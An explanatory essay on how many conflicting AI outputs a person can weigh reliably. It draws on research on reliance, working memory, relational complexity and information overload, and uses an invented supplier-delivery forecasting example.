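# How much conflicting AI output a person can judge reliably, and whether training raises the limit

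## The task, and what would count as raising a limit

A person who puts the same question to several AI systems, or who oversees several systems at once, has to decide what to believe when their answers disagree. This requires holding the answers in mind, drawing on further information, combining answers that conflict, and keeping this up over hours. A person could fail at any of these first. Psychologists have studied each of them for decades, mostly without AI, and researchers in human-computer interaction have more recently studied AI systems as advisers. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) point out in *More Isn't Always Better* that most of this newer work concerns a single AI adviser. Much of the evidence on panels of advisers therefore has to come from older research on memory, advice and information overload.

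Many people can compare AI systems. About half of US adults ever use an AI chatbot (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). In the same survey, 44% use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 17% Copilot, with smaller shares for four others (Pew Research Center, *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, 2026). The seven shares add up to 116%, so the average user has a little over two chatbots. That doesn't mean people put the same question to both, but some commercial products are made for this. Tsuchiya and Baba mention TeamAI, a workspace that sends one prompt to several language models and shows the answers side by side.

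### One question, five answers

In this invented example, a manager asks five AI systems for the probability that a supplier will deliver an order of parts on time. They answer 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.20, and each gives three reasons. The system that answered 0.80 cites the supplier's punctual record, finished stock in its warehouse and a carrier with spare trucks. The system that answered 0.20 cites two late orders last month, a dispute over an unpaid invoice and a strike vote at the port.

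Each answer, with its reasons, is an *output*, and the outputs that one person sees on the same question form a *panel*. This panel is in *conflict*, meaning that its outputs cannot all be right. For these forecasts, "right" means right to act on. The manager has one decision to make about one order, such as whether to pay for a backup supplier. At 0.80 she would probably do nothing, and at 0.20 she would probably pay. The forecasts conflict in this sense even though no single delivery could refute any of them, since a supplier given a 0.20 chance may still deliver on time, and even though two systems with different information could both be giving sensible numbers.

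*Load* is how much a manager has to judge: the outputs, their reasons and the comparisons between them. It grows faster than the number of outputs, because *n* outputs make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. With three reasons per output, five outputs bring 15 reasons and 10 pairs, while nine bring 27 reasons and 36 pairs. She doesn't have to check every pair, since sorting the five numbers from high to low spares her most of the comparisons. Reasons are harder to sort. Even if the stock in the warehouse and the strike vote are both real, she still has to work out whether the stock helps if the port closes.

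### Measuring what people do with advice

Most experiments on this kind of decision use the *judge-advisor procedure*, in which a person answers a question, sees advice, and then gives a final answer. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced it for advice between people. Studies with an AI advisor surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), and typically used systems that predict a single label, which the judge could accept or reject.

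Tsuchiya and Baba extended the procedure to panels of AI advisers. In one of their tasks, a participant reads seven facts about a person, predicts whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, and rates her confidence on a seven-point scale. She then reads predictions from one, three or five advisers in turn, each with a short explanation. To show that she has read each explanation, she has to pick out the facts it highlighted. Then she answers again.

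The first answer is there so that researchers can tell what the advice changed. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the human one:

Pr[*a* = *y*(AI) | *y*(AI) ≠ *y*(human)]

where *a* is the final choice and the two *y*s are the recommendations. When the two agree, reliance has no value, because the final answer would look the same whether or not the person had listened.

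When a person and an AI give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four possible outcomes. A person who was right and sees wrong advice can keep her answer (correct self-reliance) or switch (overreliance). A person who was wrong and sees right advice can switch (correct AI reliance) or keep her answer (underreliance). *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who underrelies on AI by rejecting an accurate diagnosis from it.

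Appropriate reliance requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Someone who follows an accurate system on every decision may score well, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) classes this as mere compliance.

These definitions are harder to apply when a panel of AI systems disagrees. Suppose the manager first guesses that the order will arrive on time, and three of the systems agree with her while two disagree. If she keeps her view and the order is late, she has followed three wrong outputs and rejected two right ones, which is both overreliance on the majority and underreliance on the minority. Measured against the majority alone, the formula gives no value because she already agreed with the majority. Researchers who study panels have to choose which comparison to use, and results can depend on the choice.

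### Scoring a probability

Counting answers as right or wrong is too coarse for a forecast like 0.65. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the manager settles on 0.60, she scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 if the order is on time and (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36 if it is late. A forecast of 0.50 scores 0.25 either way. The system at 0.80 would score 0.04 if the order is on time and 0.64 if it is late, and the system at 0.20 would score the reverse. Because one order can't show who forecasts better, forecasters are compared by their average score over many orders.

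*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. The manager is well calibrated if about 60% of the orders to which she gives 0.60 arrive on time. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. If 60% of all orders arrive on time, a manager who answers 0.60 every time is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.24. Another manager gives 0.90 to half the orders and 0.30 to the rest, and is calibrated on both halves. She gets a better score, 0.15, because she can also tell which orders are more likely to arrive on time.

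Psychologists apply the same idea to judgments about oneself. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) compared how well people believed they would do on a memory task with how well they did. Such self-knowledge also matters for panels, because a manager who overrates her ability to weigh five outputs sees no reason to ask for fewer or to take notes.

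### The load curve

A *load curve* plots accuracy against load. *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations* (Eppler and Mengis, 2003) reviews 97 articles from management research and describes the curve's usual shape as an inverted U, in which decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse. It traces the idea to work by Schroder, Driver and Streufert in 1967. *Overload* is the falling part of the curve, where further input makes judgment worse. *The role of supplier-induced demand on the occurrence of information overload* (Rötzel, 2024) also places the start of overload at the top of the curve.

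Eppler and Mengis list seven other definitions of overload. Under one common definition, overload begins when a task requires more processing than a person can do in the time available. A manager who ignores the last four of nine outputs would then count as overloaded even if her accuracy held steady. Some authors define overload by feelings of stress or confusion, which they collect through interviews and surveys. Such reports have given inconsistent results. According to *Dealing with information overload*, overload rose with the quantity of information in some studies and fell in others. Accuracy has the advantage that someone can check it against what the supplier did.

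The inverted U is disputed. Eppler and Mengis call it controversial but finally confirmed, while *Informational stress in cognitive systems* treats it as a qualitative guideline that varies with the task and the person. Its shape for AI panels has to be measured. Tsuchiya and Baba found that small panels beat a single adviser and that larger ones brought no further gain. That is a plateau, whereas overload would make performance fall as panels grew.

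Researchers can also use the curve to test training. A second set of invented numbers gives the percentage of correct judgments at four panel sizes for managers with no training, managers who took course A, and managers who took course B.

| Outputs in the panel | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70 | 74 | 73 | 66 |
| Training A | 74 | 78 | 77 | 70 |
| Training B | 70 | 75 | 77 | 77 |

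Untrained managers' accuracy peaks at three outputs and is eight points lower at nine. Course A adds four points at every load. That improvement may be well worth paying for, but it leaves the breaking point, the load beyond which accuracy falls, at three outputs, and graduates still lose eight points by nine. Course B adds nothing for a single output, one point at three, four at five and eleven at nine, and its graduates' accuracy doesn't decline anywhere in the tested range. Only Course B raises the breaking point, and finding the new one would require testing panels of more than nine outputs.

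A training study must compare accuracy at more than one load to distinguish a higher limit from a general improvement in judgment. If the researchers had tested only panels of five outputs, they would have seen 73% accuracy without training and 77% after either course, so A and B would have looked identical. Testing only panels of nine would also have been inconclusive. B's graduates lead untrained managers by eleven points at that load, but so would graduates of a course that added eleven points at every load. A gain that grows as load passes the old peak would be evidence of a higher limit.

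Real data would be noisier. Even if every judgment were independent, a study would need more than 15,000 judgments at each load for the one-point dip without training, from 74 to 73, to reach two standard errors. The seven-point drop between five and nine outputs would need about 350 at each load. Experiments of ordinary size can show that judgment has broken down by some load, but they can locate the start of the decline only roughly.

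If the manager has ten minutes regardless of the panel's size, nine outputs leave her about a minute each, and lack of time may explain the fall. A course in faster reading could then raise the breaking point without making her any better at weighing evidence.

### Three ways to move the breaking point

A curve like B's shows that people can handle more, but not why, and "raising the limit" can mean at least three different changes.

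One way training could raise the limit is by increasing mental capacity. *Working memory* is the small store that keeps information available while people reason with it. A common estimate is that it holds around four *chunks*, each made up of several pieces of information that long-term memory already links into one unit. In *Mechanisms of Cognitive Change*, Jiang, Jones and von Bastian (2023) explain that a larger store should improve performance on any untrained task that draws on it. If practice on supplier forecasts had enlarged the manager's working memory, she should also find it easier to follow a complicated argument about something else.

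Training could instead improve how well the manager uses the capacity she already has, which Jiang and colleagues call efficiency. People can compress material, for example by remembering the digits 8, 1 and 9 as the number 819, or learn where to direct their attention. The manager might come to see a strike vote, a congested port and a delayed truck as one item, trouble with transport. These gains should appear only where the technique applies. For example, she might be able to handle nine outputs about deliveries but still only three about a medical question.

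The remaining possibility is to move work out of the head and onto paper, software or other people. Psychologists call physical actions that lighten a mental task *cognitive offloading*. The manager can write the five probabilities in a column, have a program average them (0.54), or send a colleague to find out about the port. This kind of help changes her load more than her ability. If software condenses nine outputs into one summary, accuracy plotted against panel size may look like B's curve, although the manager is judging only one output. Notes free the mind only if the person stops rehearsing what is in them. *Let it go* distinguishes substitutive offloading, where the external copy replaces the mental one, from duplicative offloading, where the person keeps both.

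Taking an aid away shows how much of an improvement depended on it. Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026), in *Get the unbalance right*, had 137 students plan routes on paper maps. One group practised with a pen that they could use to mark up the map. Their routes were on average 9% longer than the shortest possible with the pen and 16% longer without it. Each map took them 162 seconds with the pen and 238 seconds without it. Students who had practised without the pen planned routes that averaged 14% to 16% longer than the shortest possible when they worked unaided, so practising with it gave no visible advantage once it was removed. That may not matter for a manager who always has her spreadsheet open, but it matters a good deal if someone claims that the spreadsheet trained her.

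Separating capacity from efficiency is harder. Jiang and colleagues tested memory before and after training at a single load, four items, and used a statistical model to separate the two. They assumed that people either remember an item with some precision or guess at random. If a participant guesses on a quarter of trials, her estimated capacity is 0.75 × 4 = 3 items, and the spread of her other answers measures how precisely she remembers them. If the assumption is sound, this method gives more information from one load than comparing accuracies could.

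*Up, down, and all around?* (Rennie and Astle, 2025) came closer to the load-curve design. In the study, 168 adults completed twelve training sessions, with 44 of the adults assigned to a control task, and took tests at two, four and eight items before and after. The study produced no compelling evidence on whether training increased the number of items people held in memory or the precision with which they held them. The items were coloured arrows that participants had to remember for one second, a very different task from weighing fifteen reasons about a delivery.

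## How many items and relations working memory can hold

Suppose the manager has read the output that gave 0.80 and is now reading the one that gave 0.20. When she reaches the strike vote, she has to recall that another system mentioned finished stock in a warehouse, remember which system that was, and work out whether the stock still helps if the port closes. Recalling a reason, linking it to its source and relating it to other reasons all require working memory, but each can fail separately.

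Psychologists distinguish storing information from using it. *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) illustrates the difference with adding 79 and 86 mentally. Remembering a partial result while working on the rest of the sum is storage. Adding 9 to 6 is processing, because the person needs both numbers together to get the answer.

### From seven items to about four

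The best-known estimate of how many items people can store is seven. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller noted that people can sort single stimuli, such as tones, into about six or seven categories, and can repeat back about as many chunks immediately after hearing them. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, he was cautious about treating this similarity as more than a coincidence. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) suggests that Miller's "magical number" was probably a rhetorical device and that he cared more about how people stretch their memory by grouping items.

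Cowan reviewed the later experiments and estimated that the average adult can hold three to five chunks, with individuals ranging from two to six. The estimate fell because researchers found ways to stop people from using rehearsal and grouping to remember more. In an ordinary test, someone might recall eight digits by silently repeating five of them and holding only the other three in attention. Cowan wants to measure only the three. To prevent rehearsal and grouping, experimenters have participants repeat one word while the items appear, or show a large array that leaves no time for grouping. Scores then cluster around four.

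Cowan illustrates chunks with the letter string "fbicbsibmirs". Someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in it has four things to remember instead of twelve. Chess research that Cowan cites found that experts hold larger chunks than weaker players, but the same number of them. Knowledge can therefore let a person hold much more information without raising the number of chunks they can hold.

Large chunks take time to build, however. Cowan expects a chunk formed on the spot to contain no more than about four items, because a person has to attend to all of them at once to link them. A manager new to shipping could not turn fifteen unfamiliar reasons into a few large chunks on a first reading.

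The figure of four is also disputed. Cowan lists seven opposing views, including that every task has its own limit and no general number exists. *A balancing act of the brain* proposes that people usually hold four or five items and can reach seven by drawing on a reserve. Its participants scored about seven on average. Simmering and Perone (2013), in *Working Memory Capacity as a Dynamic Process*, surveyed 50 papers on how capacity develops and found that estimates varied markedly between studies and tasks.

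A limit of four may be too high for someone comparing outputs, because Cowan excluded tasks in which people must store and process items at the same time. In one such task, participants compare each new item with the one a set number of places earlier, and they find this hard even when the earlier item is only three places back. A manager who checks each new reason against earlier ones is doing something similar.

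### Slots or a shared resource

Researchers also disagree about what limits working memory. On the slot account, memory has a fixed number of places, and an item either gets one or is lost. On the resource account, people spread a limited supply of attention or memory strength over all the items they are holding, so each extra item makes the others less precise. A manager who has just read fifteen reasons should recall a few exactly and none of the rest if the slot account is right, or many of them vaguely if the resource account is right.

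Both accounts predict that performance falls as the number of items grows, which makes them hard to tell apart. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* reports growing agreement that attention limits working memory, but continuing debate over how to define and measure available attention. A widely shared view combines elements of both accounts, treating attention as a limited resource that can keep only a finite number of chunks active.

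The choice of memory model affects how researchers interpret training studies. The model that Jiang and colleagues used to separate capacity from efficiency treats each item as either in memory or lost. If memories instead fade gradually, some apparent guesses are very imprecise memories, and training that made them more precise could appear to have increased capacity.

### Losing track of who said what

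A *binding* is a temporary link between two items, such as a reason and the system that gave it. Oberauer (2019) argued in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* that people reach their limit for bindings long before their limit for items. In each of two experiments, 20 students watched two, four, six or eight words appear one at a time in a row of frames. A second after the last word, a question mark appeared in one frame, and the student had to click on the word that had been there. Besides the correct word, the choices included other words from the list, new words, or both.

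Students made more errors as the lists grew. Some clicked on a new word, probably because they had forgotten what was on the list. But nearly all of the increase came from clicking on the wrong list word, probably because students remembered the words but lost track of where they were.

In one experiment, Oberauer drew the words from a pool of 1,198 nouns, so students had rarely if ever seen the new words before. In the other, he reused the same 16 words, which made it harder to tell the current list from earlier ones. Students chose new words somewhat more often when the words were reused, but still much less often than they chose wrong words from the current list.

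Some of these choices are guesses, so Oberauer used a model to separate the two kinds of memory. A student remembers which word was in the frame with probability *P*b. If she doesn't, she still knows which words were on the list with probability *P*i and guesses among those. Otherwise she guesses among all the choices. With *L* list words among *R* choices, the chance of a correct answer is

Pr(correct) = *P*b + (1 − *P*b)[*P*i/*L* + (1 − *P*i)/*R*]

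Suppose a student studies an eight-word list, remembers half the positions (*P*b = 0.5), and chooses each answer from the eight words and four new ones. If she always knows which words were on the list, she answers correctly 56% of the time, picks a wrong list word 44% of the time and never picks a new one. If she can't tell list words from new ones when she has forgotten the position, she picks a new word 17% of the time. The kinds of error people make therefore indicate which kind of memory has failed.

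When Oberauer fitted the model to his data, *P*b fell clearly as lists grew. *P*i may also have fallen, but the evidence was weak. He also fitted a model in which memories vary continuously in strength, and again found that only the bindings got worse, so his result doesn't depend on treating memory as all-or-nothing.

In other memory tests, people do lose more items as lists grow. When asked to repeat a list in order, for example, they omit words and add ones that were not on it. Oberauer attributes these errors to weak bindings too, because a person with an imprecise binding may retrieve a blend of several words, but his two experiments did not test that explanation. He also acknowledges that students may have recognised the list words from long-term memory.

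None of these students read AI output, so applying the result to the manager is an inference. Her five outputs contain 15 reasons, each linked to the system that gave it. If people remember reasons the way they remember words in a list, she will often remember that a strike vote came up but not which system mentioned it. That may not matter if she only needs to know whether the port could close. But if she learns that one system used last month's shipping data, she needs to remember which three of the 15 reasons came from that system so she can discount them.

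Unlike the students, the manager can use the forecasts to narrow her guess. A strike vote is bad news for delivery, so it probably came from one of the two systems with low forecasts, which leaves her two systems to choose between rather than five. But the reasons she has to remember are longer than single nouns, and several systems may give similar ones in different words, which should make them easier to mix up.

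### How many things a person can relate at once

A manager who remembers every reason and its source still has to work out what the reasons mean together. Halford, Wilson and Phillips proposed measuring the difficulty of such problems by *relational complexity*, the number of variables a person must consider together in a single decision.

They explain it with the choice of a restaurant. If someone's choice depends only on how much money she has, she relates two variables, money and restaurant. If she also picks a more expensive place for an important occasion, and importance makes more difference when she has plenty of money, she has to relate three. Hunger might also make her spend more, unless she is really poor, and she then has to relate four. The complexity grows because each factor changes the effect of the others. If an important occasion added $20 to any budget, she could deal with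 it separately.

The supplier's order can become complex in the same way. A strike makes a late delivery more likely, which relates two variables. Suppose the finished stock is in a warehouse that trucks can reach without using the port. The effect of a strike then depends on whether that stock exists, and the stock helps only if the carrier has trucks to collect it. The trucks don't help if the supplier holds the goods back over the unpaid invoice. The delivery, strike, stock, trucks and invoice make five variables. Of the four facts that affect the delivery, two come from the output that gave 0.80 and two from the one that gave 0.20.

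Halford and colleagues put the limit for adults at about four variables at once, though they call it a soft limit. They tested it with bar graphs in *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005). The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading this kind of data. They looked at graphs of made-up results on everyday topics and had to choose the wording that correctly completed a description. Raemon (2019) reproduces part of the method in *What experiments would demonstrate "upper limits of augmented working memory?"*.

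In the problems about cake, a two-way interaction might be that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. In a three-way interaction, how much stronger it is would depend on a third variable, such as whether the cakes had icing. The problems went up to five-way interactions.

More complex interactions need more bars, so the researchers tried to keep the amount of material constant by comparing one four-way interaction, which takes 16 bars, with two three-way interactions of eight bars each. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions.

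Participants became less confident as the problems grew more complex, and *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) quotes some who said, "I kept losing information." In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warns that an overloaded person at work may simplify the task and make the wrong decision. A manager who considers only the strike and the stock would be simplifying the task in this way.

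Halford's group counted variables differently in its two papers. The 1998 count included the outcome, so a two-way interaction had three variables. In 2005 the group worded the descriptions so that readers would treat a preference for fresh over frozen cake as a single thing, and a four-way interaction had four variables. The manager's problem has five variables by the 1998 count but corresponds to a four-way interaction in the 2005 experiment. Experienced academics began to have trouble with four-way interactions, though they did better on them than on five-way ones.

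This evidence is also limited to thirty people reading one kind of graph. People interpret interactions differently in bar graphs and line graphs, according to *Gestalt laws of perceptual organisation and graph comprehension* (2012), so part of the difficulty may have come from the format. But verbal problems show a similar pattern. *What Makes Mental Modeling Difficult?* used comparisons such as "Henry is more organized and less helpful than Brian." Adding a third statement reduced accuracy more when each statement compared people on two traits instead of one.

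Hansell, Halford and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, call this limit of four comparable to Cowan's and suggest that difficulty with complex relations might explain both. In their sample of 787 people aged 15 to 29, scores on relational tasks correlated at 0.48 with scores on working memory tests. The abilities overlap, but many people are better at one than the other, so the two limits may not be the same. Training that increased memory span would not necessarily help people relate what they remember.

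### Chunking and splitting

People often deal with problems with more than four variables. Halford and colleagues explain that people do this by merging variables or by splitting the problem into stages.

Merging variables is called conceptual chunking. *Planning Following Stroke* (Andrews, Halford and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of speed, which is distance divided by time, though a driver can read it from a dial as one number. While the driver thinks of speed as one number, she can't work out how it would change if the same trip took longer. The manager could likewise merge the stock, the trucks and the invoice into a single question, whether the goods can come by road. She would then have two factors to consider instead of four, but if someone paid the invoice tomorrow, she would have to consider the three separately again to see what had changed.

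An AI system's forecast is also a chunk of this kind. The manager can easily compare 0.80 with 0.20, but she can't tell from the numbers why the systems disagree.

Splitting a problem into stages, called segmentation, makes the load depend on the hardest stage rather than the number of stages, which is why counting a box of peas is tedious but easy. The manager might first find out whether the supplier will release the stock, then whether the carrier can collect it, and then consider the port. This works well if she can settle each question before moving on.

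Judging each reason separately and adding up the results works badly when the reasons interact, because it misses the effect of one on another. She would then count the warehouse stock as good news even if nobody could collect it.

The hardest part of a problem can also be deciding how to split it. In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, their reply to critics, Halford and colleagues discuss this puzzle: if Friday is five days after the day before yesterday, what day is tomorrow? If Sunday is day 1 and tomorrow is day *x*, the puzzle becomes *x* + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, so *x* is 4 and tomorrow is Wednesday. The arithmetic is easy, but most people find the worded puzzle frustrating because they have to see how all the parts fit together before they can choose the steps. Similarly, a manager might need more help dividing up the supplier problem than answering the questions it contains.

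### Objections to relational complexity

Chunking and segmentation also make the theory harder to test. If people do well on a supposedly complex task, the theory's defenders can say those people must have simplified it. Pascual-Leone, one of the commentators on the 1998 paper, called this a loophole for explaining away awkward results. Halford and colleagues replied that people can't process interacting variables one at a time, and that this gives researchers an objective rule for counting them. They also said they had predicted the effects of complexity on several tasks, including balance-scale problems, before observing them. But they accepted that researchers must know how people carry out a task before judging its complexity.

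Chalmers and McGonigle objected that people can often solve ordering problems without relating the statements to each other. After long training to choose A over B, B over C and so on, both people and pigeons tend to choose B over D, perhaps only because they have learned to prefer some items. The reply accepts this explanation for tasks with such training. But someone who hears just once that Tom is smarter than John and John is smarter than Stan needs both statements to place John in the middle.

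The same critics argued that, on this theory, ordering eight items would require relating eight variables at once. Halford and colleagues answered that people can insert one item at a time and never need to relate more than three at once.

In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, Du and Sun (2022) had 220 students put letters in order from statements such as "G > K", without notes or a time limit. The students averaged 9.66 out of 10 on problems with three letters and 9.52 on problems with four letters, which Du and Sun classed as requiring students to relate four variables. These scores could have two explanations. The students may have inserted one letter at a time, and so perhaps never related more than three variables, or they may have combined all the statements at once, in which case relating four variables was easy for them.

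Researchers would face the same difficulty with panels of AI systems. A manager who reads five outputs and counts the reasons for and against a late delivery has a fairly easy task. Tracing how the reasons in those same outputs interact is much harder.

### What a screen changes

The manager doesn't have to do any of this from memory, since the five outputs can stay on her screen under the names of the systems that wrote them. That solves much of the binding problem, because she can look if she forgets which system mentioned the strike vote. She is also no longer limited to consulting about four reasons. Cowan left out experiments in which the items stayed visible during recall, because people could then refill their memory as often as they liked.

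But she still has to relate the reasons to one another. In the graph experiment, participants could see everything they needed throughout, but still did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Raemon quotes a Wikipedia passage that reasonably attributes this to a limit on relating information, since nobody had to remember it.

Raemon describes a similar experience with another blogger's diagram of what makes workers productive. Any small part of it made sense to him, but he couldn't explain the whole diagram even while looking at it. He was still fairly sure that he could follow more with a diagram than without one.

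A display can make it easier to relate pieces of information if people can use it to build up an answer. In their reply, Halford and colleagues describe a task in which children learn the order of several blocks from one statement at a time. Children did much better when they could put the blocks in order as they went, because each decision then involved at most one relation. Similarly, the manager could work out whether the goods can come by road and write down the answer before she turns to the strike. If her screen only shows five outputs side by side, she still has to notice that the trucks in one answer matter because of the strike vote in another.

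## What more information does to accuracy and confidence

A manager who can't reconcile 0.80 with 0.20 will probably ask for more information. She can quickly query a sixth system or have the first five expand on their reasons. Psychologists have tested whether more information helps by giving people facts in stages and recording, after each stage, how often they were right and how sure they were. The classic experiments didn't involve AI, and the facts came from files and tables rather than from advisers with their own opinions.

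### Accuracy and confidence as the file grows

In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp asked 32 judges, eight of them clinical psychologists and the rest students, about the personality and behaviour of a real man. They read his case file in four instalments, each covering a later period of his life, and answered the same 25 questions after each one. Each question had five options, so guessing would have scored 20%. The judges scored 26% after the first instalment and 28% after the last, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. They also changed fewer of their answers as they read more.

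Slovic (1973), in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, described a similar experiment with eight expert handicappers, who predict horse races for betting. According to *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, each handicapper looked through 88 variables, such as the jockey's record and the weight the horse would carry, and picked the 5, 10, 20 and 40 he would most like to have. He then ranked the top five horses in each of 40 past races four times, using more of his chosen variables each time. Slovic's team had disguised the races so that nobody could recognise them.

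Each race had ten horses, so a random pick would find the winner 10% of the time. According to Collins, in *Additional information*, the handicappers with five variables picked the winner 17% of the time and expected to do so 19% of the time. With ten variables, they were still right 17% of the time but expected to be right 24% of the time. With 40, they were right no more often, but their confidence had passed 30%.

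Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found the same pattern in three studies. The psychologist Art Markman describes one of them in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). People who knew college football well predicted the winners of games between unnamed teams. They started with six statistics for each team and received six more at a time until they had 30. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 67%, and their confidence rose from 68% to 79%.

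*Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026) measures overconfidence with a Bias Index, which is average confidence minus average accuracy. The index grew in all three experiments.

| Experiment | Information | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskamp | 1 to 4 instalments | 26% to 28% | 33% to 53% | 7 to 25 points |
| Slovic | 5 to 40 variables | 17% throughout | 19% to over 30% | 2 to over 13 points |
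| Tsai and colleagues | 6 to 30 statistics | 63% to 67% | 68% to 79% | 5 to 12 points |

Accuracy can rise only if the new information is useful, so flat accuracy doesn't prove that these people had reached a mental limit. Slovic's handicappers chose their best five variables first, so by their own ranking the other 35 mattered less. Oskamp used a single case, and the later instalments may have contained little that helped answer his questions. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing information whose value they know. Hong and colleagues adapted Oskamp's procedure for students diagnosing illnesses, and made sure that the symptoms in later stages better distinguished the four possible diagnoses.

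The averages also hide differences between people. In the extracts from his talk in Big Al's *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020), Slovic calls the flat line somewhat misleading because three of the eight handicappers became less accurate with more information, two became more accurate, and three stayed about the same. But each handicapper judged 40 races, so one extra winner moves a score by 2.5 percentage points, and a little luck could have put someone in a different group.

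### Relying on a few cues, inconsistently

A *cue* is a piece of information that someone uses to predict something else, such as a supplier's record as a sign of whether the next order will be late. Researchers can estimate how heavily an expert relies on each cue by collecting her judgments on many cases and finding the weights that best reproduce them:

judgment ≈ *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

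Each *x* is the value of a cue and each *w* is its weight. In one such study, stock market analysts predicted the long-term growth of 50 securities and then explained how much weight they had given to earnings, dividends and other factors. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence counts at least eight studies of this type, and reports that the fitted formula always described the experts' decisions more accurately than the experts' own explanations did. The experts overestimated the importance of minor factors and underestimated how much their answers depended on a few major ones.

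The psychologist Roger Shepard guessed that this happens because people remember having thought about each factor at some point and don't notice that they seldom consider more than one or two at once. If he was right, a manager could read 15 reasons and sincerely believe she had weighed them all when only two had determined her decision.

People also weigh the same information differently from one judgment to the next. Slovic had his handicappers judge races a second time with the same information and counted how often they changed their pick for first place, how often they changed any of the five ranks, and how far horses moved in the ranking. The handicappers were considerably inconsistent on all three measures, and more so when they had more variables.

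Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, discusses two kinds of weighted sum that predict outcomes better than human judges do. In one, researchers calculate the weights from past outcomes. In the other, they calculate the weights from a judge's own past decisions, so that the formula imitates her. The imitation can beat the judge because it uses the same weights every time, whereas her judgment varies from day to day. Dawes also argues that even sums with random weights do better than real judges.

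Inconsistency can cancel out the benefit of more information. Suppose the manager has nine yes-or-no signs of whether an order will arrive on time, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. She would be right 78% of the time if she went with the majority of three signs, and 90% of the time if she went with the majority of all nine.

But she reads the signs and forms an impression instead of counting. With three signs, suppose her impression contradicts the majority in 5% of cases, which lowers her accuracy to 76%. With nine signs she has more to juggle, and suppose her impression now contradicts the majority in 18% of cases. Her accuracy is

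0.90 × 0.82 + 0.10 × 0.18 ≈ 0.76

She has three times as much information but is right exactly as often as before. She would also have stayed at 76% if she had read all nine signs but let only the first three affect her impression. If she contradicted the majority in 25% of cases, her accuracy would drop to 70%, and her load curve would turn down. Whether her accuracy levels off or falls depends on how fast her inconsistency grows compared with the value of the added signs. In practice the added signs would be worth less than in this example, since signs about the same supplier tend to overlap.

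People often turn down this kind of help. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, gave participants five cues about prospective jurors and asked which jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult an equation that classified 77% of the jurors correctly. The three experiments tested whether people neglect such equations partly because they overrate their own intuition.

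The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts making important judgments would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and use a simple formula. Their advice applies only where someone has a suitable formula, which needs the same cues in every case and usually a record of outcomes to show that it works. The manager could build one from punctuality records and stock levels. But it would miss a dispute over an invoice, which might come up once in a hundred orders, and if it simply added up the cues, it would also miss how the strike changes the value of the stock.

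### Why confidence rises anyway

Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for their limited ability to use extra information. In the example, a manager who correctly judged how informative the signs are but forgot about her own slips would be overconfident, at 78% with three signs and 90% with nine.

Markman adds that a longer list gives people more freedom to choose what to use. Some of the 30 football statistics will favour each team, so someone who already leans towards one can find more support for it. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence similarly says that analysts tend to form a picture first and then select the pieces that fit. Many people may form that picture sooner than they expect. Across the seven studies in *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2018), by Klein and O'Brien, people needed less evidence than they had predicted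 to decide whether they liked something. Evidence that arrives after that point can make a person more confident with little chance of changing her answer.

The kind of information matters as well. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence distinguishes four kinds: further detail on factors an analyst already considers, facts about minor factors, corrections to key facts, and a better understanding of which factors matter. It argues that the first two make up most of what analysts receive and add almost nothing to accuracy, but still increase confidence because so much material seems to support the conclusion. For the manager, a fourth paragraph on the supplier's excellent record would be further detail. Learning that the finished stock had already gone to another customer would correct a key fact, and might be more useful than everything else on her screen.

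Confidence can still be useful. In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate* (Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues, 2026), 503 people judged whether news headlines were accurate. Those who were more confident in a specific judgment were more likely to be right, although people with more confidence in their abilities in general were more often wrong. The manager may therefore be right more often on orders she feels sure about than on orders she doubts, even if extra reading has inflated her confidence in all of them.

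### When new information contradicts the old

In the experiments, handicappers and football experts received mixed statistics, but nobody wrote the later material to oppose the earlier. A panel of conflicting AI outputs does contain opposing material, which can lower people's confidence instead of raising it.

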